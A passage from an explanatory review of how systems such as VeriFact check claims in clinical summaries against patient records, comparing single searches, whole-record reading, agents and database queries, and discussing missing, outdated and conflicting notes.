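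In other ways, a verifier has less room for error. An answer with four of five facts scores 0.8 in BRIE, but a judge with only four of the five facts it needs may give the wrong verdict. If each of five facts had an independent 0.80 chance of appearing, only about a third of answers would contain all five (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

The results carry over best to claims about counts, trends and whole periods, where the verifier needs the same complete list as the person asking the question. One BRIE question was about a patient's history of pancreatitis, which doctors often diagnose from a high level of the enzyme lipase. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported episodes in December 2020 and May 2022 but left out admissions in June and August 2022, when the patient's lipase was normal. Suppose a summary claimed that lipase was high at every pancreatitis admission. A judge that saw only the two earlier episodes might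 accept the claim, although the two missing admissions refute it.

BRIE is weaker evidence for a simple join, or for a cause that one note states outright, because the wording of the claim makes it much clearer what to search for. A direct test would need multi-note claims with known verdicts and the complete set of facts behind each one, which VeriFact's public data don't include.

### Searching for each part of a claim

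A verifier could split a multi-note claim into questions and run a separate search for each one. For the antibiotic claim, it would search for the bacteria in the patient's urine and for the drugs she took home. If separate searches raised the chance of finding each of five facts from 0.90 to 0.97, the chance of finding all five would rise from 0.59 to 0.86.

Pavlíček and colleagues tested a version of this in which a language model writes up to three questions, searches for each, and can then run up to three follow-up searches. They used 293 claims from FEVER, its harder version FEVER 2.0, and AVeriTeC. With the small collections of passages, accuracy stayed at 81.0% on FEVER, fell from 74.2% to 69.9% on FEVER 2.0, and fell from 65.0% to 64.0% on AVeriTeC. Calls to the model rose from about one per claim to more than four.

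The method could add little in that setting because the first search had already found nearly all the evidence. But it also failed to help when the researchers used the full collections, including 20.8 million passages from Wikipedia. Accuracy with a single search was 17 to 29 points lower there, and the extra questions did not recover the loss.

One possible reason is that the judge could read only eight passages. After each search, the program reselected the eight by comparing every candidate with the original claim, so a new passage could push out one the judge needed. In the Acme example, the passage about Alder looks less relevant to the claim than almost anything about Acme. A verifier could avoid losing such passages by reserving a few places for each question.

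The researchers also tried a stricter method that puts each answer into the next question, so the program has to find Mira's name before it searches for her birthplace. This keeps the passages in an accepted chain together, but the small model often failed to complete the steps, and accuracy on FEVER 2.0 dropped to 51.6%. A stronger model might do better. Most FEVER claims need only one sentence of evidence, so these results are a poor guide to claims that need five sentences.

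Even if separate queries work well for joins and causes, they don't solve the problem of checking a claim like "remained afebrile", which can be split naturally only into the days of the stay.

### Searching by time period

For claims about a whole stay, a verifier could run the same search once for each day. If the stay lasted ten days and the verifier could keep 50 facts, it would take the five best from each day, whereas an ordinary search might take all 50 from the three days with the longest notes. Searching by day makes it much more likely that the retrieved facts cover the whole of a trend, but it could still miss a single fever that isn't among the top five facts for its day. Searching for "The patient had a fever" would rank that reading higher than searching for the claim "The patient remained afebrile", which a single fever is enough to refute.

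Each fact needs the date of the event as well as the date of the note. If a doctor pastes Monday's fever into Friday's note, a search that uses note dates will put the fever on Friday. When Cahoon and colleagues extracted facts for BRIE, they had the model convert phrases such as "last week" into calendar dates. VeriFact labels its facts only with the time of the note.

No one seems to have tested this kind of search directly on claims, but BRIE offers indirect evidence. To write alternative answers, the program turned time frames such as "most recent only" into start and end dates, then gave the model only the facts from that period. Physicians judged 96.5% of the answers accurate and 91.6% complete for the interpretations they accepted. This suggests that filtering by date works when the facts have correct dates. But the model wrote its questions from the same facts, so the test couldn't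 detect events that the extraction had missed. BRIE's agents could also filter notes by date and still had lower recall than dense search. That may be because they had to search by keyword.

### Storing timelines and summaries

The verifier can also combine facts from the notes in advance. If it stores "The patient's highest temperature during the stay was 37.4°C", checking the claim about fever takes one fact instead of sixty, and the chance of finding the evidence rises from r⁶⁰ to r. A stored list of admissions with dates and reasons would do the same for claims that count admissions.

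BRIE's questions come from a timeline of this kind. In a sample of 25 patients, the notes averaged about 100,000 tokens and the timeline about 33,000 after deduplication. The deduplication instructions keep admissions on different dates as separate entries to preserve counts, and they keep both sides of a contradiction. Physicians with access to the full charts judged 89.8% of the answers from these timelines complete, although here too the questions could only cover events in the timeline. For four patients, even the shortened timeline was too long for Gemini 2.5 Pro's million-token window.

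A summary saves more space but leaves out more. Pham and colleagues had language models write outlines of 479 novels at about a tenth of the original length, then used the outlines to write claims. After training on such claims, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that read the full books labelled 76.0% of new pairs of claims correctly. On NoCha, where readers had written the claims, it scored only 32.2%. Pham and colleagues think this is because readers ask about details that the outlines often omit. The two sets of claims differ in other ways too, but a stored patient summary would have the same weakness, because it can support only the claims that its writer anticipated.

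The summary would also be a model-written text that the verifier treats as true. If it left out a fever, every later check against it would repeat the mistake. A safer design would use the summary to find the relevant notes and have the judge read those notes. The outlines worked well for finding the right chapters. When a model wrote claims directly from a whole book, 28.9% of them had wrong chapter references, compared with 4.6% when it worked from the outlines.

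A hospital may not need a language model to build the timeline for temperatures and blood tests. It usually stores these measurements in database tables, and an ordinary program can find the highest temperature of a stay or list every creatinine value in order. To check "remained afebrile", a program could query every recorded temperature, without a top N limit. VeriFact and BRIE both use only the written notes.

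## Should the judge read the whole record, or an agent search it?

A single search can miss a fact needed to check a claim that draws on several notes, and a list of fifty results can fill up before it includes all the evidence. A verifier can get evidence to the judge in three other ways. It can skip the search and put the whole record in the context window. It can use an *agent*, a language model that searches in several rounds and chooses each search after reading the earlier results. It can also turn the claim into a database query when the hospital stores the relevant data in tables.

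Reading the whole record should help most with claims about causes, because nobody has to guess in advance which notes matter. An agent should help with claims that link separate facts. For example, once it has found which bacteria were in the patient's urine, it can look for drugs that work against them. Queries should suit counts and trends in measurements. The evidence is uneven, partly because most tests on long patient records use questions rather than claims. These tests apply only indirectly to verification, where the claim already names what to look for.

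### Reading the whole text

The first direct comparison used novels. For *FABLES* (2024), people who had read 26 recent books labelled 3,158 claims from model-written summaries of them, at a cost of $40 per summary. The researchers then tried to automate the work on seven of the books, each shorter than 125,000 tokens. These books had 723 claims, of which the readers had marked 69 as unfaithful to the book. The table gives the F1 score for each label:

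| Evidence | Judge | Unfaithful claims | Faithful claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.167 | 0.305 |
| Quotes chosen by the readers | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.259 | 0.675 |
| Five passages from a BM25 search | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.249 | 0.779 |
| Whole book | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.386 | 0.932 |
| Whole book | Claude 3 Opus | 0.582 | 0.955 |

On unfaithful claims, GPT-4 Turbo with five passages scored only slightly better than the 0.174 a program would get by flagging every claim. Providing the whole book helped, but not enough to make either model a reliable checker. Claude scored 0.955 on faithful claims, barely above the 0.950 a program would get by accepting every claim.

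The search had little chance of working in this test because five passages of at most 256 tokens cover only about 1% of a 125,000-token book. Karpinska and colleagues later found that GPT-4o did much better with fifty excerpts than with five. The readers' own quotes worked no better than the search, probably because they were short and hard to follow out of context. Some claims also had no natural quote, and one reader complained that a broad claim could have twenty or thirty supporting quotations.

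*STORYSUMM* (2024) retested the whole-text method on summaries of short stories, with GPT-4 as the judge. It was the best automatic method tested, but its balanced accuracy was only 67%, where guessing would give 50%. It caught 71% of the errors the researchers classed as easy, while human readers caught 93%. Since the stories were short, length can't explain those misses. All these models are now old, so the scores are weak evidence of what a current model would catch.

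### What longer records do to accuracy

*ObGynLongBench* (Xiang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much accuracy a model loses when it has to find the evidence itself. Its 1,500 multiple-choice questions cover decisions in the care of 976 pregnant patients at one hospital. Each of 17 models answered every question three times: with only the relevant evidence, with all the records from the day of the decision, and with the patient's full history up to that point, which averaged about 31,000 tokens.

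Models were 14.5 points less accurate on average when given the full history instead of just the relevant evidence, with individual drops of 7.6 to 22.7 points. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, fell from 79.1% to 68.7%. With longer histories, accuracy was lower and the models' explanations used less of the relevant evidence. But the older notes did help, since 14 of the 17 models did better with the full history than with one day's records.

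Giving the judge only the relevant evidence is equivalent to giving it the results of a perfect search, which no verifier has. With a real search that returned ten chunks of the record, three Qwen3.5 models averaged 58.9%, compared with 59.6% when they read the whole record. Searching used about a seventh as many tokens as reading everything.

Mistakes also clustered by patient. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 61.4% of second questions about a patient correctly when it had answered the first one correctly, and 48.8% when it had answered the first one wrong. If judges behave the same way, some summaries will have far more wrong verdicts than average.

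*ClinTraceBench* (Wang, Zhao and Zhao, 2026) compared more ways of giving a model a patient's history. A language model turned the structured records of 385 patients from MIMIC-IV, a successor to MIMIC-III, into artificial conversations between patient and clinician. Four models then answered 6,271 questions. The ranges below run from the weakest to the strongest model in each column. The last column covers questions the model should decline because the history doesn't answer them.

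| What the model received | All questions | One lab value | Trend across visits | Declined correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 63–71% | 78–84% | 26–47% | 70–91% |
| Five visits from a dense search | 60–70% | 74–80% | 27–43% | 71–92% |
| Table of each visit | 58–60% | 89–92% | 21–41% | 44–66% |
| Short model-written summary | 46–50% | 35–36% | 26–34% | 74–94% |

No model answered half of the trend questions correctly, though the full conversation contained every value needed to answer them. Giving a judge the whole record is therefore not enough to settle a claim such as "creatinine rose steadily". More text also gave the models more opportunity to invent an answer. When given only the latest visit, they correctly declined to answer 88–99% of the unanswerable questions. Accuracy was 13 to 14 points lower for the longest quarter of histories than for the shortest, but length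 may not be the whole reason, because sicker patients have longer histories.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether condensed histories preserve a stated link between a finding and a diagnosis. They inserted 19 sentences in which a physician made such a link, then had a model condense the conversations into summaries or stored memories. Models working from the condensed versions recovered at most one of the 19. The condensed versions usually kept the lab result but dropped the link, and that kind of loss would hide a wrong "due to" in the text being checked.

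Real records contain a lot of repetition, probably much more than these artificial conversations. *The Verbose Context Problem in Medical Records* (Kaul, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines one source of bulk, the medical codes attached to every event. A code written out in words, such as "ICD-10 I21: Acute myocardial infarction", takes 8 to 20 tokens, and a record can contain thousands of them. The paper's questions cover groups of 10 to 50 artificial patients, and most are 64,000 to 256,000 tokens long. Performance fell as the text grew. Compressing the text, for example by turning it into images, made the answers worse.

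The effect of pasted notes on a judge that reads the whole record is therefore still unmeasured. Removing copied text with TRACE barely changed how well models extracted clinical details, which suggests that copied text mainly adds text to process. But extracting details is easier than weighing conflicting ones, so this result may not apply to a judge.

### How an agent searches

The most careful test of an agent on patient records is *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues, 2026), from Munich. It studied multiple myeloma, a blood cancer that patients often live with for many years. One of its questions is whether a patient's cancer has become resistant to three classes of drugs, and the answer can depend on a decade of treatment notes.

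The agent first picks relevant instructions from a library of 41 short guides. Under one of them, a treatment the patient received outranks one that a doctor only planned. The agent then writes a search plan and has up to eight rounds to carry it out. In each round it can search the documents by keyword (filtering by date and type), look up lab results, or run a calculator for a clinical score. It keeps a list of what it has found and what is still missing. When searches keep failing, the program asks for more results, then shortens the query, then drops the date limits. The final answer cites its sources.

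Two oncologists independently answered each question from the patient's chart, and a senior haematologist settled disagreements. This left 469 questions about 100 patients. The researchers also tested 89 questions about 20 patients from MIMIC-IV without adapting the system. Every method used the same model, gpt-oss-120b:

| Method | All Munich questions | Simple lookup | Several dates | Several criteria | MIMIC-IV patients |
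|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single dense search | 71.5% | 79.0% | 74.4% | 48.9% | 79.2% |
| Iterative retrieval | 75.4% | 82.4% | 77.6% | 55.4% | 77.9% |
| Full context | 75.8% | 85.0% | 75.7% | 55.7% | 74.1% |
| Agent | 79.6% | 86.2% | 79.5% | 65.1% | 84.9% |

Iterative retrieval also searches more than once, but it follows a fixed routine and has no library, lab lookup or calculators. The agent scored 4.2 points higher than iterative retrieval and 3.8 points higher than full context. Its lead over both was largest on questions with several criteria, at more than 9 points. For the ten patients with the longest records, the agent was 13.5 points ahead of full context. Those records exceeded about 245,000 tokens, roughly twice gpt-oss-120b's context limit, so "full context" left out their oldest documents.

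The library contributed most to the agent's score. Without it, the score fell to 76.6%, only 0.8 points above full context. On questions with several criteria, it fell to 53.3%, below full context. Removing any other single component, such as the search plan or the calculators, lowered the score by at most 0.4 points. The full-context model never received the library's guides, so much of the agent's advantage may come from good written instructions rather than from searching in rounds. The same hospital also wrote the questions, and Moll and colleagues acknowledge that the system may fit them unusually well.

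The lead also depended on the model. With Gemma 4 31B, iterative retrieval scored 82.4%, the agent 81.6% and full context 81.3%. With Qwen3-Next 80B, the three methods scored within a point of one another. The agent helped most with models that scored poorly with the other two methods.

The agent's mistakes were about as common as the oncologists' disagreements, but more serious. The agent made errors on 12.2% of questions, and 58% of those errors could have changed a treatment decision. The oncologists disagreed on 13.6% of questions, and only 19% of those disagreements were that serious.

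### Where agents gained less

In the pregnancy study, an agent raised the average of the three Qwen3.5 models from 59.6% to 64.2%, with the largest gain on questions that drew on distant parts of the history. This fits the Munich pattern, since these models are fairly small. On the BRIE benchmark, however, agents had lower recall than a dense search. Kaul and colleagues also found that splitting the work into several steps gained too little to justify the expense, but they had designed their questions to resist splitting, so their result is weak evidence about a claim concerning one patient.

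The tests described so far all use question answering. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (Ai, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) tested agents on claims directly. It used 718 claims from expert-maintained databases in molecular biology, astronomy and nuclear physics. One false claim is that the protein CSK directly activates the protein SRC. The systems had to search the scientific literature and decide whether it supports each claim. The paper's own agent, ProClaim, extracts relevant facts from each paper it reads, labels them as for, against or neutral, and stores them in a file outside the model's context.

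Claude Sonnet 4.6, given a single search that returned five abstracts, matched the experts on about 47% of the claims, averaged over the whole collection. ProClaim reached 73%, and the general-purpose agents Claude Code and Codex reached 68%. But more elaborate procedures did not always do better than the single search. OpenScholar, which searches and then revises its own answer, reached about 31% because it so often declined to give a verdict. FIRE, on which Usmanova and colleagues based the repeated search in their test, reached about 55% overall but only 8% on the nuclear physics claims, where the single search scored 13%.

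The researchers then fixed the set of papers to see what else the agent contributed. They used 200 of the claims and gave Sonnet the papers that ProClaim had found, in a single call:

| Evidence and method | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|
| Abstracts, single call | 65% |
| Full text where available, single call | 70% |
| ProClaim's extracted facts, single call | 77% |
| ProClaim's complete procedure | 77% |

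So the agent was useful for finding papers and extracting facts, but an ordinary judge did just as well once it had those facts. Two agents that did their own searches and kept everything in their context scored 60% and 63%. This suggests that a hospital should have an agent collect the evidence and pass it to a separate judge. The good result with extracted facts may not carry over to VeriFact's index, because ProClaim uses the claim to decide which facts to extract, whereas VeriFact extracts facts before there is a claim to check.

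More searching didn't always help either. Agreement on the astronomy claims was 50% when the program prompted the agent to continue every time, and 73% when a small trained model scored whether the evidence was sufficient. Each group had only 40 claims, so the exact gap is uncertain.

### Turning a claim into a query

Zhang, Nagesh and colleagues (2024), in *DOSSIER*, built a verifier that queries a hospital's tables of vital signs, lab results and drug doses. In one of their examples, the claim is that a patient's diastolic pressure was below 60 at least three times after doctors first prescribed a vasopressor. (Diastolic pressure is the lower of the two blood-pressure numbers.)

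The program first identifies the medical terms in the claim and matches them to a standard vocabulary. A language model then receives the claim, these terms and the tables' column headings, and writes a query in SQL, the usual language for databases. It never receives the patient's data. In simplified form, the query is:

```
SELECT time, value FROM vitals
WHERE name = 'diastolic blood pressure'
  AND value < 60
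  AND time > (SELECT MIN(time) FROM medications
              WHERE drug_class = 'vasopressor')
```

A medication table would list a specific drug, such as norepinephrine, rather than its class, "vasopressor". DOSSIER therefore connects the patient's tables to a collection of 7.3 million medical relations, such as which drugs belong to which class. The model also converts "at least three" into a row count of 3 or more.

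Suppose that a patient has these fictional entries:

| Time | Entry | Counts? |
|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | Diastolic pressure 52 | No, before the first vasopressor |
| 10:00 | Norepinephrine started | Sets the starting time |
| 10:30 | Diastolic pressure 55 | Yes |
| 12:00 | Diastolic pressure 61 | No, not below 60 |
| 14:00 | Diastolic pressure 58 | Yes |
| 18:00 | Diastolic pressure 57 | Yes |

The query returns three rows, so the claim is true. A claim of "at least four" would be false. Without the time condition, the query would have returned four rows, and that false claim would have appeared true.

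Zhang and colleagues generated 4,250 claims about 100 hospital stays from 20 templates and tested the system on them. With Claude 2, a 2023 model, the system was right on 84.2% of claims that needed one table and no outside medical knowledge, and on 68.9% to 75.1% of those that needed the medical relations. Half the claims were labeled "not enough information", so always giving that verdict would score about 50%. On 500 claims reworded to sound more natural, accuracy dropped from 79.4% to 73.8%.

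Of 50 errors examined, mistakes in writing queries caused 40% and missed medical terms caused 34%. In one case, the model checked a claim about heart rates below 142 by writing a query for rates of 142 or more.

DOSSIER also returns "not enough information" whenever a query finds no rows, which is a problem for claims like "The patient remained afebrile." If a patient had sixty normal readings, a query for temperatures above 38°C would find nothing, and the claim would go unsupported. A hospital would need a query that first confirms that the readings exist and cover the stay, then finds the highest. Claims about trends also need defined terms. If creatinine goes 1.1, 1.4, 1.3, 1.8, 2.3, somebody has to decide whether it rose "steadily" despite the small dip.

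### Cost, speed and ease of checking

In the Munich study, the median time per question was 2.3 seconds for a single search, 5.0 for full context, 6.6 for iterative retrieval and 20.9 for the agent. At those speeds, checking thirty claims one after another would take the agent more than ten minutes and the single search just over one. Running the checks in parallel would shorten the wait but wouldn't remove the cost of each check.

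Rereading the whole record for every claim gets expensive. Checking thirty claims this way against the median emergency chart that Patterson and colleagues measured would take almost 3 million tokens. Providers often charge less for repeated text. The judge could also check several claims in one call, but doing so might make it less accurate. A smaller model can also save money. In Wang and colleagues' test, answering every question from the full conversation cost $106 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and $26 with Claude Haiku 4.5, and Haiku was slightly more accurate.

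The number of tokens an agent uses depends on how often it searches. In the pregnancy study, the agent used about 36,000 tokens per question, not much more than reading the full history, because those histories were short. DOSSIER uses about 2,000 tokens per claim, however long the record is.

Queries are also the easiest to audit. A doctor who can't read SQL can still look at the rows, and a list of heart rates above 142 would quickly expose the mistake in the example above. An agent leaves a log of its searches and usually cites only a few documents, a median of two in Munich. Reviewers there checked 96 of the agent's answers. The citations fully supported all 48 answers that matched the experts' and 26 of the 48 that didn't. A sound citation therefore doesn't guarantee the right answer, although some of those 26 may have been defensible readings of the record.

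A verdict is hardest to check when the judge reads the whole record, because a reader cannot tell which of several hundred notes the judge relied on unless the judge quotes them. If the text was produced using intermediate summaries, the verifier can keep those too. *VeriTrail* (2025), which reuses 22 of the books from the novel study, links each section of a book to the summaries written from it, so a reader can trace a claim back to its source.

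### Which claims suit which approach

None of these studies compares all three approaches on the same multi-note claims. The pairings below are therefore inferences from the separate results, using the examples from the previous section:

| Claim | Probably the best approach | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| She went home on an antibiotic that works against her infection | Agent | It stops before the second search |
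| Three admissions for pancreatitis in 2022 | Query for the admissions, then their notes | The table gives a different diagnosis |
| Creatinine rose steadily | Query | The query uses the wrong definition of "steadily" |
| The patient remained afebrile | Query | The program treats an empty result as missing data |
| Intubated due to worsening septic shock | Full reading of the notes from those days | The judge infers a cause from the timing |

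To check the cause, reading a few days of notes seems better than reading the whole record, since accuracy falls as the text gets longer. The agent's tools also need to return enough evidence. For example, the lab lookup in the Munich system returns five results per test by default, which is too few to check a trend over a three-week stay.

Most claims in a summary need only one fact, and for those a single search is faster than reading the whole record or having an agent search it, and about as good. A verifier could start with a single search and use the slower methods only for claims that contain a count, a trend, a cause or a word such as "remained". A language model could sort the claims, but it would sometimes make mistakes. For example, it might classify "Her kidneys recovered" as a single-fact claim, although checking it takes a series of creatinine values.

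## What can be concluded when the record is silent, outdated or wrong?

Better searching helps only if the record contains the answer, and sometimes the answer is missing, out of date or wrong. The judge can't easily detect these problems because it receives only the reference context.

### Four situations that look alike

Any of these situations can lead to a negative verdict (the examples are fictional):

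| Situation | Example | What the user should do |
|---|---|---|
| The record contradicts the statement | The summary lists a drug that the doctors had stopped | Open the conflicting note, decide which is right, and correct the summary or the record |
| The record covers the matter but never mentions the statement | The summary reports a seizure, and the daily notes describe none | Delete the statement unless someone who was there confirms it |
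| A note mentions it, but the search missed the note | The summary has "vomiting" and a nurse wrote "emesis x3" | Search again in other words, then keep the statement and add its source |
| Nobody ever put the information in the record | The patient told her doctor at the bedside that she had stopped a medicine | Check with the author or the patient, and document the answer |

The judge returned Not Addressed for the claim that the man with cholangitis had presented with vomiting, because the reference context didn't mention it. Any of the last three situations would cause this omission. MIMIC-III has no notes from the emergency department, where a clinician would probably have recorded vomiting on arrival. But a language model wrote this summary from the notes alone, so it had no other source of information about the patient. Either the search missed a note that mentions vomiting, or the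 model added the claim, perhaps because vomiting often goes with nausea.

If the man's own doctor had written the same sentence, the most likely explanation would be that notes are missing from the record. The verdict is the same in both cases, but the user should search the record again if an LLM wrote the sentence and check with the doctor if the doctor wrote it.

### Not Supported or Not Addressed?

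VeriFact has only two negative labels for these four situations, and the clinicians often disagreed about when to use them. When at least one of the three chose a given negative label, two of them agreed only 31% to 51% of the time.

The definitions may be part of the problem. Chung and colleagues define Not Supported propositions as "not supported, partially supported, or contradicted". Read literally, "not supported" includes a proposition that no note mentions, which is also the definition of Not Addressed.

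VeriFact overuses Not Supported, and its search may be one reason. The search returns the facts nearest to the proposition, even when none are close, so the reference context nearly always contains something on a related topic. The judge first decides whether the context addresses the proposition. If it counts related facts as addressing it, the judge can then choose only Supported or Not Supported. That would explain why it marked the cardiomyopathy claim Not Supported.

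A stricter prompt might help by requiring the judge to name the conflicting or incomplete fact before answering Not Supported, and to answer Not Addressed if it can't. The judge could cite the nurses' notes for the claim about the breathing tube, but it would have nothing to cite for cardiomyopathy.

### Summaries by people who knew more

The choice between the two labels matters most for doctor-written summaries, whose authors knew things that the available notes leave out. Here are Chung and colleagues' results for them, with VeriFact's best configuration in each case:

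| Comparison | Atomic claims | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Two clinicians, three labels | 73.3% | 66.6% |
| VeriFact and the consensus, three labels | 64.9% | 66.8% |
| VeriFact and the consensus, negative labels merged | 79.2% | 78.5% |

With three labels, VeriFact did clearly worse than the clinicians on atomic claims, given that it was compared with a consensus, which is easier to match than another individual. Merging the negative labels raised its agreement by 14.3 points for atomic claims and 11.7 for sentences. In the configuration that scored 64.9%, about 40% of the disagreements were only about which negative label to use. In the rest, VeriFact and the consensus disagreed about whether to accept the claim.

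VeriFact's 79% on doctor-written claims is in one way a better result than its 88.8% on atomic claims from model-written summaries. A rater who always answered Supported would have matched or beaten VeriFact on the model-written claims but done worse than it on the doctor-written ones, where the published agreement and AC1 imply that the consensus marked at most about 76% Supported.

At many hospitals, doctors will edit a model's draft and add things that no note contains. Chung and colleagues expect agreement on atomic claims to fall from 88.8% towards 79.2% for these mixed texts. If the hospital keeps all three labels, the lower figure should be 64.9% rather than 79.2%.

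### Why a failed search is weak evidence

*EviSearch* (Ahuja, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when a program treats a failed search as proof that the information is absent. The system fills in a 133-column table from reports of prostate cancer trials. Several agents extract each value, and a verifier then reads the cited page, works out its own answer and compares the two.

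In one version, the program deleted a value whenever the verifier couldn't reproduce it. This affected only 2.1% of all cells, but 53% of the deleted values were correct. The verifier's readings also introduced errors in more cells (0.34%) than they corrected (0.26%). Ahuja and colleagues explain that when a verifier can't find a value, it can't tell whether the value is absent or was missed.

They therefore chose a design that can keep such values, marks them and sends them to a human reviewer. They also tell the agent that makes the final decision that the verifier's failure to find a value is not evidence of absence. That goes a little too far, because a rejection did make an error much more likely. By their scoring, 47% of the deleted values were wrong, compared with about 8% of the finished table. A rejection was still too weak a reason to delete a value automatically.

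A short calculation shows why. Let p be the probability, before the search, that the record supports a statement. Let r be the retrieval recall, here the chance that the search finds the support if it exists. Assume that the search never returns a fact that wrongly looks like support. If the search finds nothing, the probability that the support exists anyway is:

p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)]

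For a model-written summary, p might be 0.95. With a recall of 0.90, the result is 0.095/(0.095 + 0.05), or about 66%. After a failed search with a fairly good program, the record would still probably support the statement. The table gives the same probability for other values:

| Probability of support before the search | Recall 0.80 | Recall 0.90 | Recall 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 79% | 66% | 16% |
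| 0.65 | 27% | 16% | 2% |

The lower row is closer to a doctor-written summary, where a failed search is stronger evidence that the notes lack the information. These recall values are assumptions, because the clinicians didn't mark which facts they based their labels on.

A second search that also has a recall of 0.90 and misses facts independently of the first would cut the 66% to 16%. A search that only rewords the statement will tend to miss the same facts, so it is better to change the method, for example by using keywords or going through the notes day by day. The verifier should also report what it searched. EviSearch accepts an empty cell only if the agent lists the pages it read and what they contain.

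Even so, checking every blank is a lot of work. EviSearch's accuracy would be 95.2% if people reviewed the cells where its extraction agents disagreed or its verifier couldn't reproduce the value. Also reviewing the cells that both agents left empty would raise it to 98.0%, but those cells make up nearly half the table. Both figures assume that the reviewer corrects every error.

### When silence supports a negative statement

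The record directly supports the claim "The patient has no history of diabetes" if a doctor wrote "no diabetes". But if the claim is true, the notes may well never mention diabetes at all. In that case, how much the missing mention supports the claim depends on how likely the notes would be to mention the disease if the patient had it.

Suppose that 10% of similar patients have diabetes, that the notes mention it for 95% of those who do, and that the search finds a mention 95% of the time. The search would then find nothing for 9.75% of diabetic patients and for all the others. The probability of diabetes after an empty search is:

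0.10 × 0.0975 / (0.10 × 0.0975 + 0.90) = 0.011

So silence lowers the probability from 10% to about 1%. Childhood asthma in an elderly patient might have the same 10% starting probability but only a 30% chance that anyone wrote it down, so an empty search would lower the probability only to about 7%. These numbers are illustrative.

A record's silence about a condition can support the claim that the patient doesn't have it when doctors nearly always record that condition, the relevant notes are in the record and the search is thorough. The search also has to cover indirect signs, because a patient's notes might list metformin, a diabetes drug, without containing the word "diabetes".

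The harm a mistake could cause matters too. A 1% chance of missing childhood asthma may be acceptable, but a 1% chance of missing a severe penicillin allergy probably isn't. For allergies, a hospital could require an explicit denial in the notes or have staff ask the patient. Under VeriFact's definitions, a condition that no note mentions is Not Addressed. This is safe but would flag many harmless statements. A separate label, such as "nothing found against it", would be more informative for the clinician.

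#### Checking a "no" by looking for a "yes"

*VERGE* (Hooman, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks a language model's "no" answers for missed evidence. It reads single clinical notes and looks for six possible warning signs of bowel cancer, such as rectal bleeding, and for a family history of the disease. When the model answers that a note doesn't report a symptom, the program searches the note for the symptom's name, synonyms and abbreviations. It ignores denials, resolved problems and mentions that don't confirm the symptom. If any evidence remains, it sends the answer back for correction.

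This check sent 189 "no" answers back, but the finished system found no more of the real symptoms than the model had found by itself (70.2% compared with 70.5%). Its precision did rise, from 76.4% to 84.9%, because it removed many false "yes" answers.

The model's uncertainty wasn't much help either. Of the 571 "no" answers it seemed unsure about, only 53 were wrong. A targeted review of them recovered 5 real findings and added 35 false ones.

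Explicit denials can also mislead. Many notes include a review of systems, a checklist of symptoms that often comes from a template with the denials already filled in. A note may therefore deny rectal bleeding in the checklist but describe it in the doctor's own words. Hooman and colleagues instructed the model to favor the narrative over the checklist, which raised recall from 71.5% to 75.5% but lowered precision from 70.6% to 62.5%. With 702 real findings in the data, that means about 28 more true findings and 109 more false ones.

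These notes were short, with a median of 383 tokens, and one clinician labelled them. In a whole record, the program would also have to determine whether bleeding in 2019 contradicts a denial of bleeding in 2024.

### Noticing what is missing

A Not Addressed verdict depends on noticing that something isn't there, which language models have often done badly. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models a complete poem, list of numbers or set of code changes, along with a copy missing about a tenth of the lines, and asked them to list the missing lines. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged an F1 of only 71.2%.

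Three of the models also did the reverse task, finding foreign lines that the researchers had inserted. They scored at least 86% on it, and 56.9% lower on average at finding missing lines. Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is the attention mechanism, which lets a model relate each piece of text to the others, because a gap gives it nothing to attend to. Marking each missing line with a placeholder raised scores by 35.7% on average. All 14 models are from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do much better on this exact task.

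Later tests have found the same weakness in models that review other people's work. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models with 7 to 14 billion parameters reviewed lists of acceptable answers and caught planted wrong entries six to seven times as often as missing ones. A frontier model seemed to catch the two kinds of error at much closer rates, but it also tended to suggest additions to lists that were already complete. After a correction for this tendency, it showed no reliable ability to find missing answers.

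Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested LLM judges on medical notes. They took notes that matched the transcript of a consultation and removed, added or altered one fact in each. Eight versions of a judge scored each flawed note and the original. When a fact had been added or altered, the judges gave the flawed note the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs, counting ties as half. When a fact had been removed, they did so in 50% to 63% of pairs, and guessing would give 50%. Changing the wording, using several votes and optimising the prompt automatically did not make the judges usable on single notes.

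Checking the note one fact at a time worked better. Fox and colleagues had a program list the facts in the transcript and then check whether each one appeared in the note. This flagged 24.6% of the notes with a missing fact and 2.7% of the complete ones. A single prompt with the same procedure flagged 36.9% and 6.2%. Both methods still missed most omissions, and they did badly when the note repeated the missing fact under another heading. The researchers work at Composo, a company whose own judge was among those tested.

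These results are less worrying for Not Addressed verdicts than they seem. AbsenceBench models had to work out what was missing, whereas VeriFact's judge is given a specific claim to look for. Fox and colleagues found that about a third of their improvement came from having a list of facts and the rest from giving a separate verdict on each one, which VeriFact already does.

The weakness matters more for a statement like "There were no complications," which rules out bleeding, infection, blood clots and much else without naming any of them. A verifier could list specific complications and search for each, but it would miss any that weren't on the list.

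### Outdated, mistaken and conflicting notes

VeriFact treats every fact from the record as true, even when two facts disagree. Chung and colleagues point out that an error can remain in old notes after a doctor has corrected it in a newer one, and the search can still return the old version. Suppose a patient's notes give pneumonia as the diagnosis on Monday, and a scan on Wednesday shows that she doesn't have it. A summary that reports pneumonia as her final diagnosis is wrong, but VeriFact could still mark it as supported if the reference context contains only Monday's notes.

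A verifier could choose between conflicting facts in several ways:

| Rule | When it works | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Believe the newest note | A doctor has revised the diagnosis | Someone pasted Monday's diagnosis into Friday's note |
| Believe the majority of notes | Several clinicians checked independently | Most of the notes are copies |
| Believe the narrative over a template | The template filled in a denial automatically | The narrative describes a symptom that later went away |
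| Believe test results and orders | The statement is about something measured | The statement is about a symptom or a reason |
| Keep both facts, with their dates | The reader needs the history | The reader needs one answer now |

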